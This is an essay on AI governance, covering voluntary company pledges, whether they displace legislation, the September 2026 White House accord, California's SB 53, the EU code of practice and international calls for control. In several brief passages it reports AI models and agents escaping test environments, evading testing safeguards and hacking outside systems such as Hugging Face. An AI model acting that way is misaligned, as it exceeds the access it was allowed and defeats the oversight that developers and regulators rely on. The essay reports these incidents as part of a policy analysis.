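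Outside review is harder for AI than for climate. Researchers can estimate a country's emissions from fuel statistics and satellite data even if its government doesn't cooperate, but only the company that owns an unreleased AI model can give access to it. The AI safety institutes could therefore act as reviewers only if they had a right to see models and internal records, and permission to publish what they found. The Paris agreement's reviewers cannot judge whether a pledge is adequate, and AI companies would probably ask for the same restriction.

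The hardest requirement to meet is the common measure, because AI has no equivalent of tonnes of emissions. The computing power used to train a model can be measured, but a small model with weaker safeguards can be more dangerous than a large one. Test results would be more relevant, but they often differ between institutes. Without a common measure, a rule that each pledge must go further than the last means little. In 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, it could argue that its new policy was better overall, and critics had no agreed way to show otherwise.

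Negotiators could avoid this problem by measuring effort instead of risk. Each company might pledge how many days outside testers will have with a model before its release, what share of its models they will examine, and how quickly it will report a serious incident. Anyone could compare these figures, and a company that lowered one would have to do so in public. The figures would not show whether a model is safe, since a company could give testers 60 days and then ignore their findings. But they would be a clear improvement on the Hiroshima reports, and companies could start next year.

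Such a system would still do little about a company that refused to take part. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, four players could partly make up for a free rider by giving all 80 of their chips, which would reduce the risk of the loss to 40 percent. Careful AI developers may have no way to compensate for a reckless one. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that governments should keep pledge and review but combine it with agreements that give nonparticipants a reason to join. Their example was a plan to phase down a group of powerful greenhouse gases under the Montreal Protocol. Governments adopted it in October 2016, with a future ban on trade in those gases with countries that stay out. The countries that control the supply of advanced computer chips could try something similar by selling them only to developers that let outsiders test their models.

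## Do voluntary commitments displace legislation?

A voluntary programme that achieves little may only waste people's time, but it does damage if it replaces a law that would have worked better. Scholars call this crowding out. The claim is that a voluntary measure makes legislation less likely, delays it or weakens it, and Floridi's governance illusion depends on this claim.

Good evidence that voluntary commitments displace legislation would show that a particular law was likely to pass and that a pledge stopped it. The absence of an AI law in a country with an AI pledge doesn't prove displacement, because its parliament might never have passed one even without the pledge.

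### Video games in 1994

The American video game industry's experience suggests that voluntary commitments can displace legislation. After Senate hearings on violent games, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl introduced a bill in February 1994 to create a federal ratings commission, but they gave the industry a year to set up a credible system of its own. The companies had a ratings board running by September, and the senators dropped the bill.

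The public probably benefited from this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) kept testing shops by sending in unaccompanied teenagers. In 2000, 85 percent of them bought a game rated for players 17 and over, and by 2010 only 13 percent did. Crowding out legislation can therefore be harmless or even useful, if the industry carries out the voluntary measure and an outsider keeps monitoring it.

### How much a company has to offer

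In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model how companies can prevent a law. The companies first decide how far to restrain themselves. Campaigners then decide whether to lobby for a law, which takes money and time up front. If they go ahead, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. The companies can avoid the lobbying and the rule by restraining themselves just enough that a law is no longer worth campaigning for.

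In a simplified version that allows for failure, campaigners go ahead if

*p* × (*W* − *v*) > *L*

where *W* is what the law would be worth to them, *v* is what the voluntary measure already gives them, *L* is the cost of the campaign and *p* is its chance of success. The companies therefore need to offer *W* − *L*/*p*. Suppose that the law is worth 100 and the campaign costs 30. If the campaign is certain to succeed, the companies have to offer 70. If it has an even chance they can offer 40, and if its chance is 30 percent they need offer nothing.

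Maxwell and colleagues found some support for the model in American data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more in states where environmental groups had more members and so could more easily demand a law. This suggests that companies respond to the threat of a law, but not that their response prevented one.

The outcome can be good for everyone in the model. The campaigners are as well off as if they had fought for the law, the companies avoid a stricter rule, and nobody spends money on lobbying. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, accept that crowding out may have such benefits, but add that they might be smaller than those of government regulation and depend on companies making a genuine effort.

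People who would have benefited from the law without helping to pay for the campaign can still lose. If the campaign had an even chance of success, they would have got 100 half the time and 40 the rest, an average of 70, and now they get 40. The model also assumes that campaigners can judge what the companies are offering and that the companies will keep their commitments. A chemical plant that has installed a filter will probably keep it, but an AI company can quickly rewrite its safety framework, and outsiders often can't tell how well it follows the current one.

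Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, follow the same contest over time and find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but delays regulation. If no regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to avoid or end a boycott, and activists benefit. If a regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to keep it from stepping in, and activists lose.

Both models pose a problem for critics who say AI pledges displace legislation. Companies would offer a weak pledge if they thought a law was unlikely, and in that case there was little for the pledge to displace. Companies also join voluntary programmes for reasons other than avoiding regulation. Several American climate programmes of the 1990s began without a serious threat of regulation and attracted members with free information about saving energy.

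### Do voluntary measures reduce support for a law?

A law can also lose support because people think the problem is already being dealt with. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this on voters, activists and government officials, the groups whose demands usually lead to environmental laws. They recruited the activists with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation group. In each experiment, they looked at how people responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes.

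Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect on officials and activists is more worrying, because they know the subject and might have been expected to recognise a weak programme. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined, so companies that want to avoid a law have a reason to recruit their competitors.

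Later experiments suggest why this happens. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax once they could choose a painless alternative, making green electricity the default for households. The effect disappeared when participants learned how little the alternative would achieve. If AI pledges work the same way, critics who publicise the pledges' weaknesses are already reducing the danger of displacement.

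Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI. Even if hearing about a pledge made participants slightly less supportive of an AI law, the pledge might not change any votes in Congress, particularly if few voters had heard of it.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which had been among the first to sign the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one. Two months before the meeting, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, The New York Times reported that, months before the breach, OpenAI had ignored staff who were worried about security.

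The signatories made four commitments, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes as layers:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, so that it does not hack or enter technical systems on its own initiative;
- an internal team with enough authority to run those controls;
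- assessments by independent auditors;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and the auditors. According to Sina Finance's *白宫人工智能协议* (2026), a Chinese news bulletin, the committee also receives their reports and evaluates them.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Trump said it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, but the auditors will have to do roughly that. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse. Duball notes that he left out the FTC, which has the clearest route to punishing a broken public promise because it can act against companies that deceive their customers.

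The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now appears in xAI's place.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
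| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and aim to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

These promises are more precise than most in the summit texts, and from January 1 journalists can ask each company to name its auditor. But the companies only "aim" to meet the last one, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also set no date by which the auditors must finish, and the phrase "minimum internal standards" is vague.

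### Critics and supporters of the accord

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). But he is open to companies helping to write the rules. In July he had argued in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that governments should take up a proposal from AI executives for common standards, provided that government and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. Two of the signatories, Google and Meta, give money to Brookings, as Wheeler discloses in *The empty national AI policy framework*, but this doesn't seem to have softened his criticism.

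The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) also concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that auditors must be accredited, but her question is fair. The chemical industry's outside audits did not lead to lower emissions, even though those auditors had a much more settled idea of what to check than AI auditors do.

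Supporters see the accord as a beginning. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step that charts a path towards a standard of self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it was a start and that the companies would do more.

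The accord's main advantage is speed. The companies agreed to address a specific failure about ten weeks after it happened, while Congress has spent more than three years discussing frontier AI. The accord could also make a later law easier to write. If six companies have hired auditors and learned what an audit of a frontier model involves, legislators will have a better idea of what they can require.

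### Would Congress have acted without it?

Duball calls the accord a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump still opposes. That opposition is much older than the accord. Vance expressed it in his 2025 Paris speech, where he also argued that restrictions would "unfairly benefit incumbents", according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. If a president has ruled out a law and still wants to respond to an embarrassing breach, a voluntary agreement is the obvious choice. The accord would then be partly a result of the lack of legislation, not a cause of it.

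Congress was already deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Members disagree about how much to regulate and whether a federal law should override state laws. Opponents of regulation also failed to get the law they wanted when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

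Lobbying and the race with China are other explanations for the lack of legislation. In 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, put more than $100 million behind a political group to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. This spending suggests that companies were not sure voluntary pledges would prevent legislation. Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has called for slower development, spoke at the White House of the need to win the AI race safely.

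The earlier White House commitments do not seem to have displaced legislation either. *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count*, published by Tech Policy Press, notes that the companies agreed in 2023 that their promises would last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Less than two months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley still proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to have a licence, though their plan failed.

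The accord could still affect future legislation. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that the developers were "moving together as one", and in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, that impression of unity did the most to reduce demand for regulation. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon slightly weakens that impression. State legislatures may matter more than Congress here because they are the ones passing AI laws. Duball reports that they are concentrating on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions, although some have also written parts of the companies' safety promises into law.

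The states are busiest on subjects that the accord doesn't cover, and this division of labour has a simpler explanation than displacement. A legislator can easily understand a chatbot that harms a child or a program that refuses someone a job, and constituents complain about both. Few constituents complain about a model's behaviour inside a laboratory.

### Britain's promised bill

Before the British election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The government repeated the promise more cautiously in the King's Speech that month. Ritchie and colleagues found that the government had still not acted a year later. By autumn 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was arguing that Britain did not need such a bill.

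Britain already preferred light regulation of AI before any of the AI pledges, so the summits cannot have caused that policy. In 2018, a House of Lords committee recommended a voluntary code under which companies would tell people when they used AI to make significant decisions about them. In July 2022, a year before the first White House commitments, Boris Johnson's government asked regulators to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens on AI developers.

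Rishi Sunak presented Britain's AI testing institute as an alternative to legislation. In a speech a week before the Bletchley summit, he said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and that the government was instead building its own capacity to test AI models. His alternative was an institute rather than a pledge, though it depended on the companies' voluntary promises of access. This is the clearest statement by any of the summit hosts that such measures were a substitute for legislation, but Sunak would probably not have legislated in 2023 even without the institute.

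Labour ministers at first used the voluntary agreements to argue for a law. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the agreements on testing were working well and that a bill would make them legally binding. Critics could reply that the agreements still crowded out a stronger law, since the bill would contain only what the companies had already accepted. But even a bill limited to making the testing agreements binding would have been stronger than what Britain has now.

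Britain delayed its AI bill for reasons other than voluntary commitments. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had put the bill off partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration and because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Ministers then wanted a broader bill that would also settle a bitter dispute over whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, which delayed it by at least another year. Britain's only frontier developer that rivals the largest American ones is Google DeepMind, which an American company owns. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets, so a minister might well doubt whether a British law would change much.

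### Canada's code and its failed statute

In June 2022, before Canada had a voluntary AI code, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have put legal duties on the developers and operators of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue for the worst offences.

ChatGPT appeared five months later, and ministers worried that the technology was moving faster than Parliament. In September 2023 they launched a voluntary code for companies that build or manage advanced generative AI, to apply until the law took effect. Cohere, the country's best-known developer of language models, signed it. Tobi Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, refused to support even the code, saying that Canada needed more builders and no more referees.

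The government's interest in the bill grew after companies began to sign the code, which suggests that the code did not displace the law. That autumn the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that would have extended the bill to general-purpose systems like ChatGPT, which the original text had not specifically covered.

The bill died for other reasons. Critics complained that the government had hardly consulted anyone and had left most of the important details to later regulations. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau, who led a minority government, announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended every unfinished bill. Evan Solomon, AI minister under Trudeau's successor, said he would focus less on regulation and more on economic benefits. Canada was then in a trade dispute with the United States.

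The code was meant to last only until the law arrived, but it is still in place after the bill failed. It may now make a new bill seem less urgent, and ministers can point to it when asked what they are doing about AI. If so, the code would be displacing legislation by delaying it. But a government that wants faster growth and fears American retaliation would have reasons to wait even without the code.

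### Displacement or coincidence?

None of the three countries offers as clear a case of displacement as the video game bill, which legislators dropped after the industry did what they had asked. The timing counts against displacement in Canada and gives it little support in the United States. In Britain, a prime minister offered an institute instead of a law, but the preference for voluntary measures predated that offer. The experiments show that displacement is plausible, but the AI cases so far show only that pledges and an absence of laws have occurred together.

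However, crowding out would be hard to detect even if it were common. A minister who decides not to draft a bill leaves no vote to count, and a campaign group that decides a law isn't worth pursuing may never tell anyone. Researchers could look for earlier evidence, such as clauses that were removed after companies cited a pledge as a reason to reject them. They could also repeat the Malhotra experiments with AI policy as the subject. One group of legislative staff would read about the September accord, another would also read that it has no means of enforcement, and a third would read nothing about it. All three would then say whether they supported a law requiring audits.

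The accord will also provide a more direct test if a member of Congress proposes to make its audits compulsory. If the companies keep to their dates, they will have hired their auditors by then, so the law would cost them less than it would have before. If they still oppose it, arguing that the accord makes it unnecessary, and members who had favoured audits cite that argument when voting no, critics will have the evidence they now lack that the accord displaced legislation.

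## Have AI commitments hardened into law?

At least one voluntary AI commitment has a close equivalent in law. California requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is most of what 16 companies promised at Seoul. This looks like hardening, in which the content of a soft-law text becomes hard law, though California's legislators could have got the idea elsewhere, and they did not copy the whole promise.

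### From company policies to statutes

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. The British government recommended similar frameworks just before the Bletchley summit, with thresholds clear enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one.

The Seoul commitments spread the practice to more companies in May 2024. Later that year, 17 Chinese developers made their own commitments, including one to define "realistic safety risk baselines". By January 2025, there was also a draft EU code under which signatories would adopt a framework and give it to the regulator (Pistillo, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, 2025). Three sets of legal rules now deal with frameworks.

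| Text | Wording on thresholds | Wording on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The point at which risks "would be deemed intolerable" | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | "systemic risk tiers" | Proceed only if risks are "determined to be acceptable" |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | "Defining and assessing thresholds" | Review safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" |
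| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Close to California's | Close to California's |

The laws also added duties and penalties that the Seoul text lacked.

| Rules | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Assess and reduce severe risks; signatories of the code also write a framework | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
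| SB 53 | Write, publish and follow a framework | $1 million per violation | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 72 hours |

### Where the legislators got the idea

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report incidents. Negotiators agreed on those duties in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul commitments cannot be their source. But the commitments may have influenced the code of practice, which explains how to carry out the duties. The Act required the code's drafters to take account of international approaches, and their framework has the same basic parts as the one companies promised in Seoul.

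California's legislators had also started before Seoul. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and made them liable if they failed to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, drew on their report. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

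The findings at the start of SB 53 cite the expert group and state that developers have voluntarily adopted safety frameworks as good practice, but that not all developers report enough to protect the public. The findings do not mention the Seoul summit, but it helped make voluntary frameworks more common. Three companies had one when the summit opened, and twelve had one when the legislature voted. With only a handful of company policies, legislators would have had a much weaker basis for calling frameworks an industry practice.

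New York's law draws more on California's SB 53 than on any pledge. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, reduced the fines and brought most of the text into line with SB 53.

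The American laws therefore made the promise to write a framework binding, but not the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. The easier promise survived, which is consistent with the argument of Downs and colleagues. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while several large companies had fought SB 1047. A critic could say that the voluntary text limited what legislators dared to ask for, but Newsom's veto explains their caution at least as well, because Wiener already knew that a more demanding bill would fail.

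These laws are also unusual. In a survey that excluded the United States and China, Schwab and colleagues found that no jurisdiction they studied outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every testing body they found lacks the power to act on its results.

### A definition that travelled further

The OECD's definition of an AI system is a clearer case of lawmakers borrowing from soft law, because its wording can be compared with that in legislation. The OECD adopted the definition in 2019 as part of a recommendation, which Golpayegani and colleagues class as a political commitment.

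| | OECD, 2019 | Commission's proposal, 2021 | OECD, November 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "software" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Method | Not specified | A list of techniques in an annex | "infers, from the input it receives" | "infers, from the input it receives" |

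The European Commission first proposed its own definition of AI, tied to a list of programming techniques that would have needed constant updating. The negotiators replaced it with the OECD's, and a recital in the Act says the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. The EU also influenced the OECD, which revised its text a month before the EU negotiators reached their deal, partly so that they could use it.

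The same definition, with small changes, is in SB 53 and the Council of Europe's convention. Defenders of soft law can fairly count this as a success, since a company that sells in several countries benefits when they regulate the same thing. It was also an easy success, because a definition requires nothing of anyone until a legislator attaches a duty to it.

### How a promise acquires legal force

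A legislature can make a company's promise binding without writing the promise. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework, so a developer can now be fined for breaking commitments that were once public relations. The state's attorney general enforces the law, which also gives employees who report serious dangers some protection from retaliation.

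The weakness is that companies still choose the wording of their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), SaferAI's assessment of the twelve frameworks, notes that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a company had failed to do something it said it might consider. The law may even encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break. SB 53 limits this by listing the subjects a framework must cover, including thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights. A company that makes a significant change to its framework must also publish its reasons within 30 days.

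Laws against false statements are a second route. SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their frameworks, unless they make those claims in good faith. Federal law against deceiving consumers could already cover some of these claims. This route helps most when a company has made a claim that investigators can check, such as that outsiders tested a model before its release.

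In the EU, the link between the voluntary text and the law is looser. A developer can sign the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, or refuse and show it by other means, as Meta did. The Act's duties apply either way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the largest EU fine would be $300 million, as much as the maximum fines for 300 separate violations in California.

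The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on sale, and the companies could argue that this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, the EU's rules have the same pre-release gap as the 2023 pledges.

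Scholars disagree about how far the EU's rules will affect models elsewhere, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. One argument is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe, at little cost. The other is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and building a separate version for each market would be expensive, so signatories will follow the code worldwide. The second argument is stronger for security and testing than for transparency, since a company cannot easily protect only the European copy of a model from theft.

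Schwab and colleagues also cite a comparison of the EU's incident rules with California's. The two define the relevant harms differently, and neither requires companies to report near misses. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and AI companies have started having them.

### Washington's "voluntary" access to models

The US federal government has reached some of the same results without passing a law on AI models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

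On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that these interventions amount to licensing in practice. Anthropic's 19-day loss of its best models gives other developers a strong reason to comply with government requests voluntarily.

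The arrangement has a precedent in soft law, the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in 2024. These probably made the later request easier to carry out, because officials already had contacts and some experience. The compulsion came from export laws older than any AI pledge, not from the agreements. Officials most likely used those laws because the models had become much better at hacking.

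Nobody outside the government can read the framework's rules, so AI commitments haven't quite hardened into law. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information. A licensing statute would normally specify what an applicant has to show, how long officials may take and where a company can appeal. Without those provisions, a developer can't know in advance what would satisfy the government, and outsiders can't tell whether it treats rivals equally.

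It is nearly the reverse of governance theater. The government has restrained companies while saying that it requires nothing of them.

### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe's convention would be the first binding international treaty on AI, but it is not in force. It had 21 signatories in June, when Albania signed (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU had ratified it by October, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

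The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories ratified this month, the convention would not come into force until April 2027.

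It would also change little in the EU. When the EU ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, which was already law. Other parties have more freedom over companies, because the convention lets each government choose between applying its principles to them directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first and Ukraine the second.

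The United States is very unlikely to ratify the treaty, because the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. China has not signed it. Schwab and colleagues add that the non-European countries in the negotiations were mostly rich or Latin American, and that none were African.

The AI summits don't deserve much credit for the convention either. Governments began negotiating it in 2022, the year before Bletchley, and finished the text days before the Seoul summit. It also contains nothing specific to frontier models, the main concern at those two summits.

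### The Call for Control

The most ambitious recent request for international rules came from Finland and Norway. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September, makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
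- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region get access to expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first list had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France or Japan. Most of the signatories' countries have no frontier developer, so they were asking for control over companies that build their models abroad, where the signatories can't regulate them.

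The wording is weaker than the title. The signatories asked companies to make testing mandatory, which only a government can do. They also asked UN members to "explore" an institution, but gave no date. Still, an institution that acts when a model crosses a threshold would need the thresholds that ministers at Seoul had planned to propose but never did.

A second text followed seven weeks later, at a meeting Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul company commitments and the Call among the work it builds on. Its signatories are nine governments, this time including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. (Early reports gave six governments and ten companies.) The developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal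 use, which the earlier pledges had largely neglected. The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

That last promise could matter because it ties a voluntary text to legal requirements. But companies must already obey the law where they operate, and the promise requires nothing where there are no standards. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

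### Has Floridi been proved wrong?

Floridi said that his thesis would fail if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. The history of safety frameworks is the best evidence against him. A voluntary practice spread through a non-binding text, and legislators then cited the practice when they made it compulsory. Floridi counted the Seoul summit's texts among the substitutes for enforcement, which now looks wrong for at least the companies' text.

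This is not enough to meet Floridi's test, however. SB 53 is a state law and the EU code is part of a regional law, while Floridi was writing mainly about agreements between rival powers. Legislators in California and the EU were also already at work before the Seoul summit. The summit probably made SB 53 easier to pass, but California might well have passed a similar law without it, based on the companies' 2023 policies.

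Floridi thinks soft law hardens where there is a powerful regulator and a well-defined subject. This can also explain the successes, since California and the EU had both. For example, the AI Act cites the AI ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an EU expert group that included Floridi. The EU had the power to turn the guidelines into law, which AI summits cannot do.

His third condition was a triggering event, and one occurred in 2026. The leaders behind the Call referred to AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission. If governments now negotiate a treaty, these breaches will be a rival explanation for it, as Gorbachev's restraint is for what followed the Helsinki Final Act.

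The record does not confirm Floridi's prediction either. After four summits had produced declarations, 20 countries asked for an international institution, which would be surprising if each new declaration reduced the demand for binding rules. His supporters could answer that asking commits a country to nothing and that the Call is itself another declaration. A treaty that set the thresholds mentioned in the Call would be much better evidence against him, particularly if the negotiators' papers showed that they had worked from the earlier texts and that the United States or China had accepted a limit it had previously refused.
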